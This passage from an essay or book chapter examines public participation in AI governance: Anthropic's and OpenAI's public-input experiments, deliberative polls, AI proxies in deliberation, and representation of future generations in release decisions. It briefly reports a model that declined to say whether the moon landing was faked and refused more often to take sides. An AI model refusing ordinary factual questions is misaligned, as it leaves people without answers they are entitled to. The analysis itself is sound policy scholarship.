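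*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller group from the larger one, but it recognises only two groups, and the five harmed people would be heavily outnumbered in either. If all five were in the larger group, which had about 700 members, their votes against a statement would lower its support there by less than one percentage point.

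Small groups did better when other people considered their needs. The public constitution included an instruction to choose the response most understanding of people with disabilities and most accessible to them, a subject that Anthropic's own constitution did not specifically cover. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. On a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, and the difference was particularly large for disability. Huang and colleagues thought the public's emphasis on accessibility might explain that difference.

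The models were similar in most other ways. They scored almost the same in language (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and arithmetic (85.6 and 85.2 percent), and about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model was *less* representative of American opinion, by two to three percentage points, apparently because it refused more often to take a side. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which answers such questions differently from most people.

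The researchers had considerable influence over what the public could say. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post from October 2023, openly lists their judgement calls. The team screened out anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in the pilot studies had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. Only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter probably removed a large part of the public, including many people who would encounter a model only when an employer used one on them. The moderators also removed statements about what the product could do or who should have it, such as one that would have restricted AI for people with a criminal record. Participants could influence how a chatbot talked but had no way to ask Anthropic not to release it.

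Anthropic did not bind itself to the result. It added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a new 79-page constitution, which a small internal team wrote with input from outside experts and from Claude. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), complained that this document neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons. This may be too harsh, since the thousand Americans consulted in 2023 had not considered most of what the new document covers, but Anthropic could have asked another thousand people about the draft.

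### OpenAI and its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In 2025 the company compared it with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the method.

Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. This may overstate their agreement with the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preferences, which could have made its rankings more like theirs.

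Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes with help from a model, and the company's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. They adopted some, including a rewording on political content that OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out. According to LLMBase, participants also favoured tailored political content and erotica for adults, but the reviewers adopted neither.

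There is a decent case for both refusals. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt is not thinking about what happens if a campaign orders a million tailored messages, or if children get hold of the erotica. OpenAI made much the same point. But it also wrote that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule is in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the most important rules. OpenAI also didn't show participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood their views. The participants had no chance to reconsider, as the USC librarians did when they saw the prototypes and changed their minds about some agreements.

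*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the same study, shows how a summary can drop a minority view, or even a common one. It published some 15,000 criteria that the study's participants had written or rated, covering 986 prompts. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The women who might apply are third parties, and participants spoke up for them, wanting the model to warn the manager about the law, challenge the stereotype, and state a clear moral objection to discrimination. Someone also wanted the model to keep a neutral tone.

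The researchers also made a short version of the data, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. For this prompt, it includes the legal warning and the business advantages of having women in leadership, but not the moral objection. Developers short on time will presumably use this version, although Hitzig and colleagues acknowledged that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

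In 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment as one of the methods that "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A survey is unlikely to provide that much control when the company can set aside its results.

### Forums and assemblies since late 2025

Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in a more thorough exercise in November 2025. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the exercise, a deliberative poll of 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance, and participants questioned experts and talked in small groups online.

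Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the agent protected people's privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, people in both countries wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language. A developer could easily get that wrong, since guessing is less trouble for the user.

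The companies made no public promise to follow the results. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing focus areas, and Meta called public consultation an important step towards understanding what people expect. Neither company named a product it would change. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not among the six companies.

A smaller deliberative poll in October 2025 came closer to the job applicant's problem because it covered Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares their answers with those of control groups, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from that of other news at the time. Because the subject was legislation, the participants were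 advising lawmakers, not developers.

Citizens' assemblies have mostly advised public bodies too. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, which the universities that organised the assembly published alongside a survey of 734 residents (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The universities could pass the proposals on but could not carry out most of them. Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how its own government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county can act on these recommendations because it controls its own use of AI, but it has no say in how OpenAI or Anthropic train the models it buys.

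Global consultations have reached more people but chosen them less carefully. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A random sample of that size would include about 400 people from a group making up 0.5 percent of the world's population. But people who never use Claude had no chance of being selected, and surveying more users would not have changed that. The Collective Intelligence Project consults people beyond one company's customers. Its *Global Dialogues Challenge* describes collecting answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries. In *Democracy and AI*, its review of 2025, the organisation wrote that oversight of AI exists in principle but that "usable leverage remains limited".

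The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The participants were not a sample of the public. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to such meetings.

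In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes the most ambitious plan, a global consultation in three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country, ending in a global one, could ratify or replace it. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that the models might flatten the world's moral differences. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is true, but the correction took a very long time and women had to fight for it.

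### Sending an AI instead

Deliberation takes time that most people do not have, and a developer may be unwilling to show a panel its confidential test results. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried giving each person an AI representative. The agent interviews the person and then argues on their behalf in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy.

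In the main test, 746 people tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. They could join a discussion with four AI agents themselves, send an agent in their place, or give their views to a single model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent came second. It closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness.

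In simulated discussions, the influence of agents representing people depended on factors unrelated to the strength of each person's case. Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write at length or to be less cooperative, or if they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also moved the group more than those on four rival models, so a person could lose an argument because of which company's model represented them. Anthis and colleagues recommended using such agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

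Simulating the public would be cheaper than convening a panel. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on the South Korean reactor poll. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than thinking alone did. Like Erik, the invented Scandinavian systems analyst, the agents may be useful for finding ideas, but a developer should not report their vote as the public's.

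### Advice without power

Sherry Arnstein, an American official who had worked on citizen participation in federal housing programmes, set out the classic objection to such exercises in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She arranged ways of involving the public on eight rungs:

| Rungs, from the bottom | What the public gets |
|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy | No participation, though it may look like some |
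| Informing, consultation, placation | A hearing, with no assurance that it will change anything |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | A share of the decision, or all of it |

Arnstein called the middle rungs tokenism. She wrote that participation without a shift in power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets those in charge claim that they considered everyone.

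By this standard, the AI exercises are consultation. That includes OpenAI's survey, because although the company adopted changes, it could have rejected all of them. The Korean panel had something like delegated power, at least for one decision.

Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses the public's involvement to make a system look fairer than it is. They also pointed out that people already contribute a lot of labour to machine learning, such as by labelling images, often without pay or any say in the result. A volunteer who ranks 20 sets of answers may be doing something similar, since the developer benefits from the rankings whether or not it acts on the volunteer's views.

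One reply, from Boehm's theory, is that information has value even when the people who provide it have no power. The public's list included a win condition that Anthropic's constitution had left out, the disability principle, and the model's behaviour seems to have improved once researchers trained it on that list. Developers also learned something useful from the Indian and American participants who wanted agents to ask about their culture. The lack of a vote is a poor reason to refuse such advice.

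The reply works only if the company acts on what it hears, or at least lets outsiders check whether it did. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their participants' answers, so Abiri could compare the public's principles with the constitution that Anthropic later wrote. This makes the company somewhat answerable to outsiders, though nobody can force a change. Abiri is right to distinguish transparency from legitimacy, because publishing the reasons for a decision doesn't give anybody permission to make it.

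A company that wanted to go further could promise in advance to follow a panel's answer within stated limits, as Moon did. Making the promise compulsory would be harder, at least in the United States. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, a representative council of 100 people would train for three months and then choose three constitutions from a pool drawn partly from the AI companies. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material, so the developers would help write both the options and the lessons on how to judge them.

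Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly that is independent of both the companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters do best if they hold their positions together but will settle for a hare if they stop trusting the others. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if they had trustworthy evidence that their rivals were doing so. Evaluators can't provide that evidence if the developers engage them and set the thresholds they apply. A randomly selected assembly would be harder to accuse of working for anyone. But it would still depend on evaluators for its facts, and a government that enjoys being ahead may not see the race as a stag hunt.

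### Does a poll count as a refusal?

Panels mostly answer the questions their organisers choose. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants whether to release a model, or whether to develop the next one more slowly. Pollsters have asked about the pace, and the results are less favourable to developers than 80 percent agreement with the Model Spec. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly.

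This result does not depend on one badly worded question. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one of them, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

If the American public were a single success-critical stakeholder that decided by majority vote, it would have refused to commit to the current pace of development. It would not have refused any particular model, because the poll did not cover one. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still approve of a release that fixes a dangerous fault. The poll also does not show what would satisfy people. Someone who answers "too fast" may be worried about their job, their child's chatbot or the end of humanity,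 and each worry would require something different from the developer.

People can use a product and still want its whole industry to slow down, so widespread use of AI does not establish approval, though developers might cite its more than one billion users as evidence. A student may reasonably use AI every day to keep up with her classmates and tell a pollster that she wishes everyone would slow down. Her use shows that the product is worth having when others have it too.

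A better objection is that most respondents have spent little time on the question. Opinions in Korea shifted considerably after people studied the reactors, and Americans who studied AI for three weekends might become more or less worried. Americans also cannot refuse on behalf of people in other countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

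A poll cannot veto AI development, but the 64 percent result is evidence against any developer's claim that the public has accepted the pace of AI. Only a body with authority, such as a legislature, can turn that result into an actual refusal, and voters can punish legislators who ignore them.

### Panels on Boehm's five criteria

Opinion polls and panels meet Boehm's criteria for a stakeholder's representative to different degrees:

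| Criterion | Opinion poll | Online survey, as at Anthropic and OpenAI | Deliberative panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Yes, for common opinions | Partly, because of the screening | Roughly, but often too small for rare groups |
| Authorised | No | No | Only if someone with power promises to follow it |
| Knowledgeable | Rarely | About their own values, less so about the model | Better, if the briefing is sound |
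| Collaborative | No opportunity | Hardly any | Yes |
| Committed | No | No | For a few weekends |

Boehm used "representative" to mean somebody who puts forward an organisation's position instead of a personal one. A panel is representative in a different sense, because each member is supposed to give a personal view and only the panel as a whole resembles the public. This avoids the problem that the public has no organisation to hold a position, but no single member could attend a release review and speak for everybody else. The developer would have to bring in the whole panel or a summary of its conclusions, and OpenAI's short list of criteria shows what a summary can leave out.

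Knowledge is the easiest of the five to improve, although whoever writes the briefing gains influence. To review a release, members would also need to see evidence that the developer may want to keep secret, such as the results of tests of the model's ability to hack. Courts handle a similar problem by letting jurors hear confidential evidence and forbidding them to talk about it.

Commitment is harder to get from a panel because, unlike TRW's managers, its members have no resources to put into the next cycle and usually go home before it starts. If a model turns out badly six months after its release, the panel that discussed it no longer exists. A University of Edinburgh report recommends a standing assembly for Britain (The Living Library, *Governing The Future*), which could call the developer back and ask what went wrong. But its members would learn more about AI each year and so become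 a little less like the people they were drawn from.

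## Can anyone approve on behalf of future people?

A citizens' panel can only include people who are alive, but a model released this year may affect a woman born in 2090, mostly by changing jobs, schools, science and law before then. Three obstacles keep her out of the approval step: she cannot speak yet, the technology may shape what she wants, and the decision may determine whether she is ever born.

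The silence of future people is the least of the problems with approving on their behalf. Doctors can work out much of what an unconscious patient needs even though she can't tell them. Similarly, we can be confident that people in 2090 will want clean water and will not want to die from an engineered virus. We know much less about whether they will want machines to raise their children.

Guessing gets harder if the technology changes what people want. Suppose developers release AI companions, and by 2070 most adults have grown up with one. They would probably say the release was a good idea. If developers had held the companions back, people in 2070 might find the idea creepy and be glad they did. If people would approve of whichever choice they grew up with, developers cannot use a forecast of that approval to decide. The same difficulty arose on a smaller scale when users fought to keep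 GPT-4o.

A taste can still count even if someone acquired it from a technology. Most people who can read are glad of it, and we don't usually discount their opinion just because school gave them the taste for books. But readers can put a book down and try something else, while someone in 2070 may have no way to find out what friendship was like before AI companions.

### The non-identity problem

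The most puzzling obstacle, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that our choices affect who will be born. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a month or so later, they would have had somebody else. A widely used technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Parfit asked how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars. Probably almost none of us would, and a widely used AI model could have a similar effect within a few generations.

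Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another year making it safer. If it releases the model now, a woman called Ada is born in 2090 and has a life worth 60 on a scale of well-being where any life above zero is worth living. If it waits, Ben is born instead of Ada, and his life is worth 80.

To show that the release made her worse off, Ada would have to compare her 60 with what she would have had if the developer had waited. But she would not have existed then, and she may well be glad that the developer hurried. Ben has no complaint either, since he never exists if the release is early. The early release still seems to be the worse choice, even though it leaves nobody worse off.

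Ada can name a win condition, perhaps a life worth at least 70, and the release fails to meet it. But delaying the release would not give her that life, because Ben would exist instead of her. This is awkward for Boehm's Theory W, which has the manager identify the stakeholders before negotiating a plan, because here the choice of plan decides who the stakeholders are.

The non-identity problem arises only with choices made early enough to affect who is conceived. A child who is two years old when the developer releases the model is an ordinary absent party, and the model can make her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Decisions made after Ada is conceived can also harm her. If engineers find a dangerous fault in 2100, when she is ten, and leave it in place, she is worse off than if they had fixed it.

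### What a proxy could claim for Ada

Few philosophers have concluded from this that the early release is fine. A proxy would make a different case at the review depending on which of their main replies the proxy accepted.

One reply, from Lukas Meyer and others, is that we also harm people if we cause them to live below some minimum standard, even if they are no worse off than they would have been. Suppose the minimum is 50. If the early release leaves Ada with 40, she has a complaint, even though she would not otherwise exist. A proxy could then refuse any plan that is likely to leave people without enough food, health or freedom. The proxy could not object to Ada's 60, although Ben would have had 80. Somebody also has to set the minimum, and a person living slightly below it may still be very glad to be alive.

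Another reply appeals to rights. James Woodward (1986) imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him. Ada could similarly have a right not to live under constant surveillance, and a release that makes such surveillance unavoidable might violate that right even if she owes her existence to the release. Appealing to rights lets a proxy insist on particular protections without working out how well off anyone will be. Parfit answered that someone in Ada's position might waive the right because she is glad to be alive. She might, but a proxy has no authority to waive it for her in advance.

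Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, he argued, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. This *impersonal* principle fits the natural judgment that 80 is better than 60, but it is harder to apply when the numbers of people differ. Ten billion lives worth 80 each add up to 800 billion, while 100 billion lives worth 9 each add up to 900 billion. Someone who ranks outcomes by total well-being has to prefer the second world. By the same reasoning, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than any smaller one, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

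A proxy who argues from impersonal value can object to more than one who argues from minimum standards or rights, but does not act for anyone. Pitkin's representative acts in the interest of the people represented, and neither Ada nor Ben is better off if this proxy's objection succeeds. Minimum standards and rights fit Boehm's approval step better, because a reviewer can check some critical conditions without knowing which individuals will be born.

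### Four public bodies with the job

Several countries have set up official bodies to look after future people. None of the four below could veto a law outright, but their powers to delay or obstruct one differed a good deal.

| Body | Who chooses its members | Strongest power | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | A parliamentary committee and the speaker chose the commissioner | To demand time to prepare an opinion on a bill | One term, 2001 to 2006 |
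| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Parliament | To challenge environmental permits and seek their suspension | Independent from 2008 to 2011, then a deputy ombudsman |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | Welsh ministers | To make recommendations that public bodies must answer | Since 2016 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament, from its own members | To question the government on its long-term plans | Since 1993 |

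Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law in March 2001 creating a commission for future generations. The commission, which sat inside parliament, would look for possible harm to future generations in proposed laws and could also initiate its own bills (World Future Council, 2016). The commissioner, Judge Shlomo Shoham, could comment on almost any subject before the Knesset. He aimed to concentrate on those where he could have the most effect, including education, health, the environment, the budget, and science and technology.

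The commissioner's most important power looked procedural. According to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), he had the right to enough time to prepare an opinion on a bill. If a budget had to pass by the end of December and he asked on the 20th for three more weeks, the government would have to make a concession or miss its deadline. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006) (NCFG)* reports the World Future Council's view that the commission had an informal veto. Shoham said that using the power risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", so he used it rarely, and behind the scenes. This also makes it hard to establish what he achieved, because when a government quietly amends a bill, there is little record of who asked for the change.

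The Knesset let the commission lapse after one term and later abolished it. Members objected to its cost and thought it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One complained that it did not separate supplying facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad", which he regarded as the job of elected members. In 2021 five members introduced a bill to bring the commission back (*הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים*).

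Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, had more power over individual projects. He could investigate complaints, call on polluters to stop and take part in court cases over permits. One of his investigations concerned a NATO radar station planned for a wooded hill above the city of Pécs. The Supreme Court later annulled the permit, though he can't take all the credit because residents had also fought the station for years. In 2012 a new constitution merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office and made the ombudsman for future generations a deputy with fewer powers of his own.

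The Welsh commissioner advises public bodies, originally 44 of them, on their legal duty to pursue seven long-term goals. A body that receives a formal recommendation must publish its response and take reasonable steps to follow the recommendation unless it has a good reason not to. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. She had no power to stop it herself, but the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing both cost and the environment. When campaigners tried to use the same law against a school closure, a High Court judge turned them down, partly because she thought the law protected a class of people rather than individuals. Protection as a class may be the only kind available to people in Ada's position, whose identities are not yet settled.

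Finland's committee has 17 members of parliament. Once in each parliamentary term, the government must publish a report on the long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. This gets ministers to discuss problems that will outlast them. The committee does not normally handle bills, and its effect on any particular law is hard to trace.

The two bodies that could delay decisions lost their independence or disappeared within about five years, while the two that mainly advise still exist. Four cases are weak evidence, and Hungary's reform covered every ombudsman, not just this one. But a parliament that can abolish a proxy has little reason to keep one that often gets in its way. An AI developer that could dismiss the guardian it had appointed for future people would be similarly tempted to do so just before an important launch.

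None of this settles whom such a body should represent. Fodor (2013), in *Insitutional reprezentation of future generations; successes and barriers*, studied four national institutions and found that they worked without a precise definition of "future generations". The Israeli bill of 2021 defined them as people not yet born who will at any time belong to the country's population. That definition excludes today's toddlers and everybody born abroad, and a widely used AI model will affect both.

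### Can voters protect people who come later?

A separate official might be unnecessary if present voters cared enough about the future. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Cooperating with the future*, using a game in which groups of five took turns drawing from a shared pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20 units. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

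When players decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second group, only four still had a pool, and by the fourth group none did. The researchers then had each group vote, and gave every member the median, or middle, of the five votes. All 20 pools in that version survived to the end.

Much of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose cooperative players take 10 units each and selfish ones take 20. A single selfish player then pushes the group's total to 60 and destroys the pool. If 68 percent of players are cooperative, the chance that all five members of a group are cooperative is only about 15 percent. Under the voting rule, three cooperative players are enough, and the chance of getting at least three is about 81 percent. Voting also raised the share of cooperative players to 88 percent,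 perhaps because nobody had to worry about holding back while a neighbour took 20.

Voting worked much less well when it did not bind everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 groups under partial voting, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. A safety agreement that most AI developers join and one ignores has a similar weakness.

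The players also knew exactly how much they could take, whereas nobody knows how much change from AI a society can absorb before some of the damage becomes permanent. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some groups only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50 units. It was really 40. The table gives the proportion of groups that left the pool intact:

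| | Players knew the limit | Players knew only the range |
|---|---|---|
| No voting | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Voting | 87.5% | 84.6% |

The result held up well in this study, though one of the original researchers also ran it, and its 415 participants produced only 83 group decisions. The stakes were at most a dollar each. Balmford and colleagues also mention earlier research in which electing representatives to decide for everyone, as most real democracies do, could lower cooperation.

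Nobody in these games spoke for the later groups. Voting protected those groups because most players were already willing to leave something for them, and it would not have protected them if the median player had been greedy.

### Giving the future a seat

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed including someone in decisions to argue for people not yet born. He called this role the *imaginary future generation*, and it became the main technique of the Future Design movement. A team that included Saijo tried it in a laboratory at Kochi University of Technology (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016, *Negotiating with the future*).

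Students in groups of three, arranged in sequences of five groups, had ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A paid the group 3,600 yen but cut what the next group could earn by 900 yen. Option B paid 2,700 yen and left the next group's options unchanged. Each group then divided its money and left, and the next group came in and saw the earlier choices on a whiteboard. In some sequences, the researchers told one student in each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups still to come, although this student's pay came from the current group's share.

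Seven of the 25 groups without a representative (28 percent) chose the sustainable option, compared with 21 of the 35 groups with one (60 percent). The representatives seem to have persuaded people, since 54 percent of the other students in their groups ended up favouring the sustainable option, versus 28 percent in groups without a representative. The effect was greatest among students who scored as less generous on a standard test of how much they cared about other people's outcomes. Among groups with at least one member who scored as selfish or competitive, 13 of the 21 with a representative chose the sustainable option, and none of the nine without one did.

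About 30 percent of the representatives ended up supporting the selfish option themselves. They had been told to speak for the future but had a financial reason not to, and nobody from a later group could object. A developer's employee who owns shares in the company and is assigned to speak for people in 2090 would be in much the same position.

The experiment was small. Its 60 groups came from only 12 rows, and groups could see and copy their predecessors in the same row, so they were not 60 independent tests. Kamijo and colleagues also pointed out that Japanese students may have wanted to please the professors who gave the instructions, and that the students could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

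Later studies have mostly found an effect, but not everywhere. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017), in *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, ran the game in Bangladesh and found that the representative made no difference among city dwellers. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, used a version without a separate representative. Each player imagined being the next person in line and making a request of the present one, before deciding in their own role. Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, report that this made players about 16 percent more likely to choose sustainably.

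Kuo and colleagues ran their own survey in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses. Before choosing among climate policies, a randomly selected half of the respondents answered questions that led them to imagine life in the future. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 percent, though no one had to pay the tax. Kuo and colleagues also describe another study in which the same technique did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

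Participants also tend to imagine future people who resemble themselves. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with a combined 3,174 participants, in which people chose more sustainably if future members of their own group would benefit and more selfishly if outsiders would. One experiment used Japan and China as the two groups. A proxy from California might therefore represent future Californians well but future residents of Lagos poorly.

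In both laboratory games, the later players had already signed up and wanted money, so the representative did not have to guess their wishes. The first group could not change those wishes or who the later players would be. The games show that people will make sacrifices for others who come later, but they do not test what a proxy should do about Ada, whose wishes and existence depend on the decision.

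### Future Design in Japanese towns

Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in northern Japan, has used the method longest. Its work began with a dispute about water. *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture* (Yoshioka, 2019), a town official's account, describes residents who wanted lower water rates but also expected safe, good-tasting water. The town held workshops where residents toured purification plants and tasted the water. In later exercises, some residents played the role of people living in the town decades in the future. They made new proposals and showed a stronger desire for change than residents who argued as themselves.

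The town then applied the method to its general plan, holding six residents' workshops in 2019. By September 2024 officials were considering a draft ordinance on Future Design, according to Yahaba Town's *矢巾町フューチャー・デザイン条例案の検討について* (2024). Most experiments in public participation don't get this far, but Yahaba's residents may be unusually willing to take part, and they had already spent a lot of time learning about the town's pipes.

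A survey in Suita, a city near Osaka, was quicker and reached more people. For *Thinking from the perspective of imaginary future generations changes the public perception*, Fuchigami, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025) sent a questionnaire to 2,000 households and received 696 valid replies. Residents first answered as themselves, then read two pages about Future Design and answered again as if they lived in the Suita of 2050. When they answered as residents of 2050, they were more willing to accept that the city should have raised its water rates, but the size of the increase they would accept hardly changed. Among the 201 people who gave usable figures both times, the average acceptable increase rose from 29.8 to 32.9 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

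Everyone in Suita answered in the same order, and no comparison group answered twice without imagining the future. Some people may have changed their minds because they had thought about water pipes for longer, or because they could see what the researchers hoped for. Still, imagining the future seems to make people more willing to accept a principle than to pay for it. A developer's staff might similarly agree with a speaker for future generations but keep the launch date.

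### Who appointed the speaker?

The Israeli legislator had reason to resent the commissioner's moral judgements, because a proxy for future people cannot meet either of Pitkin's formal conditions. Future people cannot appoint a proxy or dismiss one who serves them badly. Parliaments and ministers appoint and dismiss proxies on their behalf, but they answer to present voters, who benefit from some of the decisions that will harm future people.

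Nobody can yet show that such a proxy is wrong, either. Howe opposed the motorway around Newport in the name of future generations, but a commissioner who wanted it could have said that they would need the road. Ada will be able to say in 2110 which of them was right about her, but by then the decision to build the motorway or not will have influenced her opinion.

As a partial answer, the proxy could protect future people's options without trying to judge what they will want. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued in the 1980s that each generation should conserve enough natural and cultural diversity for later ones to solve their own problems and pursue their own values. Such a proxy could, for instance, require courts to keep training enough human judges for people in 2090 to go back to them, without having to predict whether those people will want AI judges.

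This also helps with the other two obstacles. If AI judges change people's tastes, those people will at least have something to compare their new tastes with. The options also belong to whoever is alive in 2090, whether Ada or Ben, so the proxy doesn't need to know which of them it is acting for. It protects something more like a right or a minimum standard than an individual's win condition.

A guardian of options still needs some view of what people will want, because it cannot keep every option open. Some options are not worth preserving, such as the skill of writing with quills. Others are dangerous, such as the ability to make a new virus at home. Options can also conflict. If one country keeps the option of building much more powerful AI without restriction, its neighbours may lose the option of living without it. But the guardian's assumptions can be modest. People will probably want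 to be alive, healthy, well informed and able to change course, whatever else they want.

Protecting options may also require fewer officials. González-Ricoy's *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term* distinguishes devices that give authority to independent bodies from devices that bind elected officials to rules they would face consequences for breaking. A rule that courts must keep enough human judges is the second kind. It involves less guesswork than asking a commissioner what unborn people would think of each new model, and it would stay in force if the commissioner were dismissed, though a later parliament could still repeal it.

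### Approving only what later people can undo

If a decision is reversible, people who had no say at the time may get one afterwards. Boehm's stud poker players kept their early bets small so that they could fold, and a developer could do something similar for future people by releasing a model only in ways that somebody can later stop.

Suppose a release is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 120 units of harm. If it is permanent, its expected value is half of 100 minus half of 120, or −10, and a reviewer should refuse it. Suppose instead that the developer can withdraw the model after the first 20 units of harm. The expected value becomes half of 100 minus half of 20, or 40. The option to withdraw makes the release worth approving, even though the reviewer knows no more than before about whether it will do good or harm.

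Reversibility replaces only part of what consent does. It gives later people something like a late veto, but the 20 units of harm still happen to people who never agreed to them. Reversal also depends on someone noticing the harm and being able and willing to act. A company that profits from a model may not meet any of these conditions quickly. By the time Ada is old enough to object, the people with the power to withdraw the technology may be those who have gained most from it.

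Models with downloadable weights fail the test most clearly, because nobody can recall them and strangers can remove their safeguards. A cautious developer could offer a model through its servers for a year and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened. This would postpone the irreversible step until there was some evidence, though a year of use with safeguards would reveal only a little about what people will do with the model once they can remove them.

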